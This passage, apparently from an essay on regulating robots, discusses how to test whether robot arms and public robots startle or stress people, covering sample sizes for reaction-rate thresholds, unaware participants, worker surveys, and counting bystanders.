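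| Bystanders | None; everyone was a volunteer | People who don't expect a robot |

People in the *Expectable Motion Unit* experiment showed many more signs of startle and surprise at the robot arm's first approach, when they didn't expect it, than in later approaches. The researchers left the first approach out when they calculated how often people reacted. Excluding it is reasonable for workers who will see the arm hundreds of times, but a passerby may meet a robot only once.

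The lower the threshold, the more people the test needs. If the true reaction rate were 15%, the chance that none of 19 people would react would be 0.85¹⁹, or about 5%. A test in which 19 people all stay calm therefore shows, with about 95% confidence, that the rate is below 15%. For the same confidence, a threshold of 5% requires 59 people and a threshold of 1% requires 299, and the test needs more people if anyone reacts. No test could prove that a robot never frightens anyone, so inspectors couldn't certify compliance with a ban on frightening people.

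Participants should also be as varied as the people who will meet the robot, which some people in Axelsson and colleagues' workshops asked for. Testing people who don't expect a robot is harder, because researchers normally need their consent. Researchers could recruit volunteers for an unrelated task and explain the real purpose afterwards, as Robinette and colleagues did with their fake fire. A city could also allow a small trial and check the robot's recordings for flinches and stumbles.

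Lasting stress needs a separate test, because a worker could stay calm during every approach and still sleep badly after three months. Nobody has good evidence for a numerical limit yet, so a rule could instead require employers to ask workers about sleep and stress before installing a robot arm and again after three months, and to slow the arm or move it further away if the answers get clearly worse. Workers should be able to answer anonymously, because those who fear for their jobs may otherwise say they are fine.

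A requirement for robots in public should count the reactions of everyone nearby, including people who aren't using the robot, because bystanders are easy to overlook. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that the car's sudden stop surprises the dog walker, but the duties they derive concern only the people in the car. They treat other road users as part of the car's surroundings. The requirement should also limit the percentage of people a robot may startle and the number it may startle in a day, because even at 1%, a robot that passes 5,000 people would startle 50.
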